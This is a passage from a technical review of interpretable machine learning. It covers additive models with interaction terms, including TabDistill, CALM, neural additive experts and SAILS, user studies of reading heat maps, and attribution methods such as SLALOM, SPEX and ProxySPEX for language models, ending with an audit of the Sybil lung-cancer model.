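Tests of TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of them variants of TabDistill. When the EBM could have only one interaction in regression, TabDistill's average rank was 1.8, against 3.6 for FAST. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. A good choice evidently matters most when a model can have few terms, which is also when people can read it. However, ranks don't show how much the error fell. Every dataset also had fewer than ten features, and therefore at most 36 pairs, so the results are weak evidence about choosing among the 4,950 pairs in a dataset with 100 features.

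Unlike FAST, TabDistill can propose a term for three features. In data on 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, it found that the geographical pattern of prices differed between sport and other models, which is an interaction of longitude, latitude and model type. Such a term needs a separate map for each model type. TabDistill could also supply the parity term to an EBM if TabPFN had learned it, which is plausible because TabPFN did well in tests on sums of parity functions of up to three features. But if TabPFN learns a false interaction, TabDistill can also pass that on to the EBM.

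### Separate curves for separate regions

*Interpretability-by-Design* introduces the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which gives a feature several curves instead of using pair terms. The values of the other features determine which curve applies. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, for example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off.

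Training has four steps:

1. Train a black box, by default XGBoost.
2. For each feature that seems to interact, draw the black box's response to that feature for every case. Then split the cases by thresholds on the other features, so that responses within each region are as similar as possible. Two levels of splits give up to four regions.
3. Keep a feature's regions only if they help the curves to reproduce the black box's predictions.
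4. Fit one curve per region to the true outcomes.

On the 24 datasets, CALM was more accurate than a single-curve EBM on 11 and level with it on 13. Compared with an EBM with pair terms, CALM was more accurate on one dataset, level on 12 and less accurate on 11. CALM added about eight curves to a GAM on average, while the EBM with pair terms added 14 or 15 heat maps.

Because a region can depend on two other features, CALM can express some three-way interactions that a GA2M can't. In one simulation, the curve for x₃ took four forms depending on the signs of x₁ and x₂. A GAM explained 48 per cent of the variance, a GA2M 71 per cent and CALM 99 per cent.

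With parity, the training procedure would fail even though the model could represent the function. The effect of x₁ is positive for half of the cases and negative for the other half. Splitting on x₂ alone gives no improvement because each side of the split has the same mix, so the procedure stops before making the second split, which would separate the two groups perfectly.

CALM's curves are also less useful than a GAM's. A single curve still shows a feature's contribution, but not always the full effect of changing that feature. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving the hour past 6 am therefore also changes the temperature's contribution, which raises the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's curve shows. The plots mark such points with a dotted line.

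### A dial between additive and flexible

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, let a feature's contribution vary continuously with the other features. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert turns the feature's value into a possible contribution. A gating network looks at all the features and assigns the experts weights that add up to 1. The contribution of feature i is the weighted average

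oᵢ = Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) gᵢₖ(xᵢ)

where gᵢₖ is the output of expert k and rᵢₖ is its weight. The prediction is a constant plus these contributions.

During training, a penalty λ discourages differences between the outputs of experts for the same feature. If each feature's experts all give the same output, the weights no longer matter and the model is a GAM. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the fraction of variance in each feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over the features. On the California house price data, varying λ had the following effects.

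| Penalty λ | Additivity | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

The best ordinary GAM in their comparison had an error of 0.558, so the fully additive setting is a slightly worse GAM than others already available. The setting with 0.90 additivity beats all of them. With λ = 0.1, which Xiong and colleagues used on all six of their datasets, the model was about as accurate as the best GA2Ms. On the same housing data, where CALM reduced a single-curve EBM's error only from 0.55 to 0.52, it matched XGBoost to within 0.01.

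The drawback is that each feature now has a band instead of a single curve. The edges of the band are the highest and lowest outputs of the feature's experts at each value. No combination of other features can push the contribution outside the band, but the band doesn't show why a particular house is near the top or the bottom. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature, whereas the number of heat maps needed to show pairwise interactions can grow with the square of the number of features. But explaining a house's position in the band requires studying the gate's parameters, and the gate has separate parameters for every ordered pair of features.

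### Drawing a black box's interactions

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the interactions inside an existing black box, one feature at a time, whereas the three methods above produce new predictive models. It relies on the fact that when cases share a value of a feature but a small change in it affects their predictions differently, the other features must be responsible. For example, in the model x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, so at a fixed x₁ it varies only with x₂.

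1. Divide the chosen feature's range into intervals and compute the black box's slope for each case, as accumulated local effects do.
2. In each interval, fit a GAM that predicts the slopes from the other features.
3. Test which of the GAM's curves differ from a flat line. Those features interact with the chosen one.
4. Compare each curve across the intervals. If it stays the same, the interaction is linear in the chosen feature. If only its height changes, the interaction is a product of two one-feature functions.
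5. Draw a single curve for either of these types. For any other type, add up the slopes across the intervals and draw one curve per interval.

When Heiß and colleagues applied SAILS to known functions with independent features and only pairwise interactions, it classified every interaction type correctly. It often failed to recognise products when features were strongly correlated or when the function included three-way interactions.

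They also applied it to an XGBoost model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, and chose solar radiation as the feature. Solar radiation interacted with all six other features, and none of the interactions was simple enough to show with a single curve. The plots still suggested plausible reasons for the interactions. Low radiation went with higher daytime consumption, perhaps because people turn on lights when it is cloudy, and high radiation raised consumption on hot days, when people need cooling.

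SAILS would report no interactions for parity, because the effect of changing x₁ is proportional to x₂x₃ and a GAM in x₂ and x₃ can't reproduce that. But Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how well the GAMs fit the slopes. The fit was 0.96 in the Tetouan model but would be zero for parity, which would be a clear warning that something is missing.

### Can people read pair terms?

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested a GA2M on 12 doctors at University Hospital Münster. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from 34 features. Limiting it to 34 of the 561 possible pairs of features lowered its AUC only from 0.852 to 0.850. Each doctor studied four curves and four heat maps, read values from them and judged statements such as "a respiratory rate of 35 carries a lower risk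 than one of 30".

The doctors read 91 per cent of the values correctly and judged 83 per cent of the statements correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did about as well on heat maps as on curves. But the researchers had picked the plots for their medical content and importance, and noted that many of the model's other heat maps showed only a weak signal. The doctors made the same complaint about the maps they saw in seven comments.

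The doctors also decided which terms a hospital should keep in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some accepted many terms but would treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only terms that matched their medical knowledge. Experts can therefore read a model correctly and still disagree about what to repair.

Each question in that study concerned a single plot. A reader may have to combine several plots to find out how a feature affects a GA2M's prediction. In the bicycle GA2M, for example, the hour appears in seven heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tested this harder task by asking 25 people how the predicted rentals change with the hour. They answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly with CALM's curves and 34 per cent with the GA2M's curve and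 heat maps. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert, the figures were 65 and 31 per cent.

The comparison favours CALM, because participants had five practice questions with its plots and none with heat maps. It also used only two questions per model. Still, the two studies are compatible, since people can read one clear heat map but have trouble adding several up in their heads.

CALM's simpler answers also have a drawback. Between 8 and 10 am on a working day, its prediction falls by 353 rentals whatever the weather. The prediction of the GA2M, which is more accurate, usually falls by between 257 and 430, depending on the other features.

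### Reporting a pair's contribution

When a GA2M makes the predictions itself, its curves and pair terms are a complete account of them, even if it misses interactions in the data. When it is used to imitate a black box, the pair terms are enough only if it closely matches the black box's outputs on new cases, including the kinds of case that matter to the user. A GA2M could not match a black box that computes the parity of three or more features, for example. Each feature should also appear in only a few pairs, so that a person can follow the explanation.

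A complete attribution for a patient with both the drug and the gene gives +1/4 to the drug, +1/4 to the gene and +1/4 to their combination. These add up to 3/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 1/4. If a user wants one number per feature, the combination's 1/4 has to be assigned to the drug, the gene or both, or else left out.

| Way of reporting | Drug | Gene | Combination |
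|---|---|---|---|
| Pair term kept separate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Pair term split equally, as in SHAP | 3/8 | 3/8 | – |
| CALM with two curves for the drug | 3/4 | 0 | – |
| CALM with two curves for the gene | 0 | 3/4 | – |

The last two rows show that a model with one contribution per feature doesn't avoid the problem. CALM usually keeps only one of two redundant sets of regions, so the feature that gets the extra curves can receive the whole joint effect. Neural additive experts can also give the whole joint effect to one feature, as Xiong and colleagues do with each product of two features when they prove that their model can approximate any GA2M.

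The equal split is a better default because it doesn't depend on such a choice, but the report should show what each contribution includes, for example "drug: 3/8, of which 1/8 is half of its joint effect with the gene". The pair term also needs purifying before it is split. For a patient who takes the drug but lacks the gene, splitting the purified term gives the drug +1/8 and the gene −3/8. If the model instead stores the whole product as one pair term, centred only on its overall average, an equal split gives each feature −1/8, so the drug's contribution changes sign even though the prediction is the same.

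## Does the additive approach work for text and images?

A GAM's curve for blood pressure is useful because a reading of 140 means the same thing for every patient. A position in a text or image has no such fixed meaning. The tenth word might be "brilliant" in one review and "the" in the next, and the central pixel might belong to a dog in one photograph and a wall in another. A GAM could include a curve for the central pixel, but that curve would reveal little about any particular photograph.

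Attribution methods for text and images therefore usually measure what happens when someone removes part of the input, such as a word, a sentence or a patch of an image. Each part i becomes a yes-or-no feature mᵢ, which is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is missing. An additive explanation of the output f is then

f(m) ≈ b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ

Each feature here takes only two values, so its curve is a straight line and the GAM is equivalent to a linear model. The weights also apply to only one input. The weight of "never" in one review may not hold for the next, so every input needs a new explanation, whereas a GAM's curves cover all inputs.

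The researcher has to choose what replaces a missing part of the input and which number to use as the output. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, replace missing words with a placeholder and blur missing image patches. For a classifier, the output is its score for one class. For a model that writes text, they calculate how likely it is to write its original answer again from the reduced input.

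One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier scores it as positive, but the score turns negative if "never" is removed. Suppose the score is +1 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them, and +1 with neither. Removing either word alone lowers the score by 2, so an explanation based on single removals gives each word +2. It predicts a score of −3 without both words, but the classifier's actual score is +1. A linear model fitted equally to all four versions gives both words a weight of zero. Neither explanation shows that the two words form a double negative.

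Removing parts has one advantage over working with tabular data, which is that the features are independent by construction if a separate coin toss decides whether each part stays. The best additive fit is then unique, and its R² is the additive share. The disadvantage is that the model has to process many inputs with about half their words missing, which look nothing like ordinary text.

### Why a transformer doesn't simply add

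Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that a simplified transformer can't represent an additive function of its tokens, except in trivial cases.

The attention layers are the reason. A transformer stores each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer updates a token's vector by adding a weighted average of vectors that it computes from the tokens in the sequence. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The proof uses an input of k copies of one token and assumes that the transformer has no information about positions.

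1. All k copies start with the same vector, so each gets an attention weight of 1/k.
2. The average of k identical vectors is that same vector, whatever k is.
3. The rest of the layer is a fixed function, so its result doesn't depend on k either, and the copies remain identical.
4. The same argument applies to every later layer. The final output is therefore the same for one copy as for a hundred.

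For k copies of a token with weight w, an additive model's output would be b + kw, which changes with k unless w is zero. Giving each position its own weight doesn't help, because adding the jth copy would change the output by wⱼ. For the output to stay the same, every weight after the first position must be zero, which leaves only constants and functions of the first token. The proof also covers layers with several attention calculations in parallel, and models such as GPT-2, in which tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

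Real transformers do receive information about positions, but Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice. To add up its tokens, the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible sequence. The number of sequences grows exponentially with length, while a network of realistic size can store only a limited number of input-output pairs.

This argument is much weaker than the proof. A sum is an average multiplied by the number of items, so a network that can work out the length of the text only has to multiply two numbers and doesn't need to memorise anything. BERT, one of the models tested, also puts a special marker at the start of every text. The marker's share of attention can shrink as the text gets longer, which could reveal the length even without position information. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a real transformer could learn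 an additive function, and finding out whether trained transformers do requires testing them.

### Tests on trained transformers

Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "movie". The texts had 15 words on average, and the log-odds of a positive label were the sum of the words' weights, so the correct relation was exactly additive. They trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller model based on BERT) and GPT-2 with one to twelve layers on these texts, and tested them on "perfect" repeated many times. The transformers' outputs hardly changed as the word was repeated, whereas the outputs of simple networks without attention rose with each repetition, roughly as they should.

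A four-layer BERT model gave log-odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". It gave −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". In an additive model that fits these outputs, "perfect" in second place must add zero, so the model predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's output was 0.0, close to the average of the log-odds for the two words alone.

However, long runs of "perfect" are a very unusual test, because the word made up only one in twenty of the words in training. On new texts of the ordinary kind, a linear model matched the outputs of a one-layer BERT with a mean squared error of 0.26. The true log-odds in these data have a variance of about 5.6. If BERT's outputs vary about as much, the linear model reproduces roughly 95 per cent of their variance, and even for the worst of the twelve transformers it reproduces about 91 per cent. An additive explanation can thus be good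 for typical texts and useless for odd ones. (A more flexible additive model, with a separate weight for each word in each position, did worse than the linear model, but since it includes the linear model as a special case, the fault must lie in the fitting.)

They also calculated SHAP values for the repeated word, which were above the true weight of 1.5 for short texts and below it for long ones. They count this as a failure to recover the true relation, but it is a failure of the transformer. If the transformer's output is the same for any number of copies of the word, an explanation of the model should divide the same total among more words as the text gets longer.

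### A value and an importance for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages tokens instead of adding them. SLALOM (softmax-linked additive log odds model) gives each token a value v and an importance s, and predicts the log-odds

F = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A token's value is the output that it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight αᵢ in the average when other tokens are present. Suppose that "boring" has a value of −2 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of +1 and an importance of −1. The output for "the" alone is +1, but when both words are present, "boring" gets 95 per cent of the weight and the output is −1.86. In an explanation of one real film review, "the" had a positive value and a very low importance.

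If a model follows this formula exactly, a few queries reveal both numbers. Each token alone gives its value. For two tokens a and b with different values, the share of a in the pair is

(F(a, b) − F(b)) / (F(a) − F(b))

and the shares determine the importances up to a constant that has no effect on the output. A text with V distinct tokens takes 2V − 1 queries. This calculation is numerically unstable, so in practice they fit SLALOM to 5,000 outputs of the model. One version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, which is fast. The other uses copies of the text with up to five tokens missing, which gives higher fidelity.

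The fidelity test removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and measured how well each method predicted the change in the model's output. The second version of SLALOM had a mean squared error up to 70 per cent lower than that of the closest competitor, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer. LIME and SHAP did about as well as that competitor. But SLALOM had been fitted to texts much like those in the test, and the comparison didn't include a linear model fitted to the same texts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from SLALOM's formula.

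### When removing words is nearly additive

SLALOM's formula can itself explain why additive explanations of a transformer sometimes work. Suppose that someone removes a set R of tokens whose shares add up to A. The remaining shares grow so that they again sum to 1, and the output changes by

F′ − F = [ Σ αᵢ(F − vᵢ) ] / (1 − A)

where the sum runs over the tokens in R. The top of the fraction has one term per removed token, so only the division by 1 − A makes the change non-additive. If the removed tokens had 5 per cent of the weight, adding up their terms gives 95 per cent of the true change. If they had half of the weight, it gives only half of the change. In a long text without dominant words, an additive explanation can therefore be accurate for small edits, even though the model takes an average. The theorem is about exact representation across texts of every length, so it doesn't determine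 how good an explanation can be near one text.

The formula also implies that removing a token lowers the output only if the token's value is above F, so a mildly positive word in a glowing review has a negative contribution. Leemann and colleagues rank tokens by a single number, exp(s) × v, which is positive for that word. Their derivative is αᵢ(vᵢ − F), and ranking by it can give a different order unless F is zero.

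SHAP ranks words about as well as SLALOM. In an insertion test, words are added to an empty text one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and a good ranking restores the prediction quickly. On film reviews, SHAP and the better version of SLALOM both scored 0.032 on average across the three transformers, where lower is better, and LIME scored 0.094. In the reverse test, which deletes the most important words first, SHAP scored 0.868 and SLALOM 0.866, where higher is better. On restaurant reviews, SHAP scored 0.854 in the deletion test and SLALOM 0.801. These tests depend only on how the words are ranked, so a single number per word can be enough to find the important ones even if it doesn't predict how much they matter. SHAP took 11.6 seconds per text, compared with 2.0 and 3.8 for the two versions of SLALOM.

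Leemann and colleagues also compared the attributions with the word weights of a naive Bayes classifier, which they used as a substitute for the correct answer. Averaged over the three transformers, the rank correlation was 0.65 for SLALOM and 0.58 for SHAP. However, the classifier is a separate model, and the transformers may rely on different words.

The tests of SLALOM's fidelity used small transformers. A test on BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, only measured how well SLALOM picked out words that people had marked as relevant (AUC 0.74).

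### Attributing an answer to passages

Large language models often answer questions from documents that a user supplies, and the user may want to know which passages led to the answer. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates each passage's influence with a linear surrogate. It removes random sets of passages, records how likely the original answer remains, and fits one weight per passage using LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.

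A linear surrogate works poorly when an answer depends on several passages together. Suppose the model can answer only if all of d particular passages are present, so that its output is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. If a coin toss decides whether each passage stays, the additive share of this function is d / (2ᵈ − 1), which is 0.67 for two passages, as in the drug-and-gene example, 0.43 for three and 0.27 for four.

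Kang and colleagues designed their method, SPEX (spectral explainer), to find such interactions in long inputs. They write the output as

f(m) = Σ F(T) χ_T(m)

where T runs over all groups of parts, and χ_T is +1 if an even number of the parts in T are present and −1 if an odd number are. F(T) is the weight of the group. This is the functional ANOVA for coin-toss features, and every term is a parity function like the one that defeats pair terms. An input with 100 sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ groups, so SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few groups have large weights.

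1. Query the model on a structured set of reduced inputs, chosen so that the unknown weights combine into several hundred separate sums. If few weights are large, most of these sums contain at most one of them.
2. Repeat this with certain parts switched between present and missing. The sign of F(T) reverses if the switch affects an odd number of the parts in T.
3. Treat the pattern of sign changes as a message that identifies T. An error-correcting code, of the kind that recovers messages sent over noisy channels, tolerates the interference from smaller weights.
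4. Subtract the term from the sums it affects, and repeat until no new terms appear.

The method doesn't depend on the input being text. TabDistill, for example, uses SPEX on tabular data.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A version of DistilBERT classified film reviews, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives R² on random reduced inputs. A dash means that fitting every pair would have taken too much computation.

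| Task and length of input | Additive | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
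| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The additive column shows how well one weight per part fits the model's outputs. The weights are estimated from thousands of outputs, so the fit should be close to the additive share. On short film reviews, an additive explanation reproduces three quarters of the variance. On questions that require combining facts, it often reproduces less than half. Adding pair terms closes much of the gap, and on HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 sentences they slightly outperform SPEX. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when there are too many pairs to fit.

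SPEX also misses more on longer inputs. It captures about four fifths of the variance that the additive fit leaves unexplained on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, but only about one fifth on the longest. Some of the missing interactions may be too numerous or too small for SPEX to find, because it assumes that only a few interactions matter.

SHAP values usually had a negative R² in these tests, as low as −17 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues don't find this surprising, since SHAP divides the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs among the input's parts. It isn't designed to predict the output when only some parts are removed. The test inputs are missing half their parts on average, a much bigger change than removing ten words from a review, so an additive explanation might do better on small edits.

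### Checking the interactions

People have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and Kang and colleagues found that the strongest interactions identified by SPEX matched these sentences better than those identified by two rival methods. In one input with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations only list the relevant sentences, without indicating how they combine. A match therefore shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that it described their interactions correctly. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

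Another example is a version of the trolley problem that several language models get wrong. A runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model must judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the error. SPEX identified a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination is typical of the original problem, in which the trolley threatens the people, and that the model may have overfitted to it.

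The researchers tested part of the explanation for a smaller Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever could cause physical strain. This is odd, because physical strain is another reason not to pull it. But when the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent. This supports SPEX's finding that the sentence had a negative effect overall, but not the particular interactions it identified.

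### Finding interactions with fewer queries

For an input with 100 parts, SPEX queried the model 31,488 times in these tests, which is impractical for many large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries about tenfold by using a pattern in the interactions. They found that when a group of parts has a large weight, the groups formed by leaving out one of its parts usually do too. This was true of more than 80 per cent of these smaller groups in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

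Boosted trees are good at learning interactions that build on smaller ones. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on random reduced inputs, calculates the weights F(T) exactly from the trees, and keeps the largest. About 200 weights match the fidelity of the full set of trees.

On four datasets, two of them with Llama models of eight billion parameters, ProxySPEX had about 15 to 25 per cent higher fidelity than LASSO, the same kind of additive surrogate as ContextCite. ProxySPEX kept improving with more queries, while LASSO levelled off, as expected when an additive fit approaches the additive share. Deleting the parts of the input that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential also changed the output by over 20 per cent more than deleting those chosen by LASSO. Additive weights can therefore rank parts less accurately when interactions are strong, although SHAP's ranking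 was competitive in the tests of SLALOM. All these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the figures may not apply to those.

ProxySPEX would probably miss an interaction among several parts of an input if no smaller group of those parts also interacts, as in three-way parity. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do badly on functions of this kind. They also admit that interactions are harder for people to understand than one number per part.

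The parts can also be components of the model itself. Butler and colleagues also switched off attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer, in a Llama model that answered history questions. The model stayed more accurate when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove than when they used LASSO. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in the later layers than in the early ones, so adding up the effects of single heads is least reliable in the later layers.

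### Patches and objects in images

With images, the result depends heavily on how the image is divided into parts. Kang and colleagues divided a photograph of a dog with a basketball into 48 patches, blurred different combinations of them, and measured how likely a vision-language model was to repeat its answer, "A dog playing with a basketball". SHAP gave high scores to patches showing the dog and the ball. SPEX also showed that the dog and the ball together contributed more than the sum of their separate effects, while different parts of the dog together contributed less than the sum of theirs, because their information overlaps.

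Some of these interactions exist only because a grid cuts the dog into pieces. Treating the whole dog as one part would remove them. Larger parts with a clear meaning can therefore make an additive explanation more accurate, and a recent audit of a medical model used this approach.

### The Sybil audit

Sybil is a neural network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from a single CT scan. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, explained its predictions in terms of lung nodules, the small growths that radiologists examine for signs of cancer. For a scan with N nodules, they approximated Sybil's log-odds as

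f ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

where nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and μ is the output for the same scan without any nodules. The second sum covers pairs of nodules.

Cutting a nodule out would leave a hole unlike anything in a real scan, so the auditors trained a generative model to fill the space with healthy lung tissue. Two radiologists judged whether each of 40 small volumes, half real and half synthetic, was real. They were right 57 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though a test this small could miss a modest ability to tell them apart. The auditors then created one version of each scan for every combination of its N nodules, ran Sybil on all 2ᴺ versions, and calculated the effects using the n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg.

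On two sets of scans, an additive model with only single-nodule effects had an R² of almost exactly 1 in most cases. Adding pair terms removed nearly all the exceptions, and the remaining failures mostly involved unusually large nodules that the generative model couldn't replace well. Sybil contains an attention layer, whose weights sum to 1, so attention inside a model doesn't rule out a nearly additive response to the presence of particular objects.

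However, some of these perfect scores are automatic. A scan with one nodule has only two versions, so a constant and one effect always fit them exactly. A scan with two nodules has four versions, which a constant, two single effects and one pair effect also always fit exactly. So the additive result is informative only for scans with at least two nodules, and the result with pair terms only for scans with at least three. The main results combine all the scans in each set, so they don't show how well the approximation works in these harder cases.

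Even when R² is perfect, the nodules may explain little of the prediction, because R² measures how well the formula tracks changes between versions of one scan, while the constant μ can contain most of the risk. Sobieski and colleagues therefore calculated what share of the predicted probability disappears when all the nodules are removed. In one scan with a missed cancer, the nodules accounted for only 11 per cent of the predicted risk. In another, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, but the cancerous nodules each lowered the score and their interaction cancelled this out. Almost all of that scan's predicted risk therefore came from the background, which a nodule-based explanation doesn't cover.

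Even if a model adds up the contributions of separate nodules, each contribution can depend on interactions between that nodule's properties. The auditors inserted 20 nodules into 12 scans at many different positions, about 200,000 insertions in all. Sybil responded less strongly to nodules near the edge of the lung, where a common type of lung cancer usually starts. Distance from the edge alone explained 7 per cent of the variance in the responses, but 46 per cent when its effect could differ between nodules. Only the malignant nodules lost influence near the edge. A GAM with separate terms for distance and malignancy would miss this interaction.

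The auditors then replaced other regions that Sybil's attention layer had highlighted. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from the joint influence of two electrodes attached to the chest. Even a well-fitting explanation limited to nodules would have counted this effect as part of the background.
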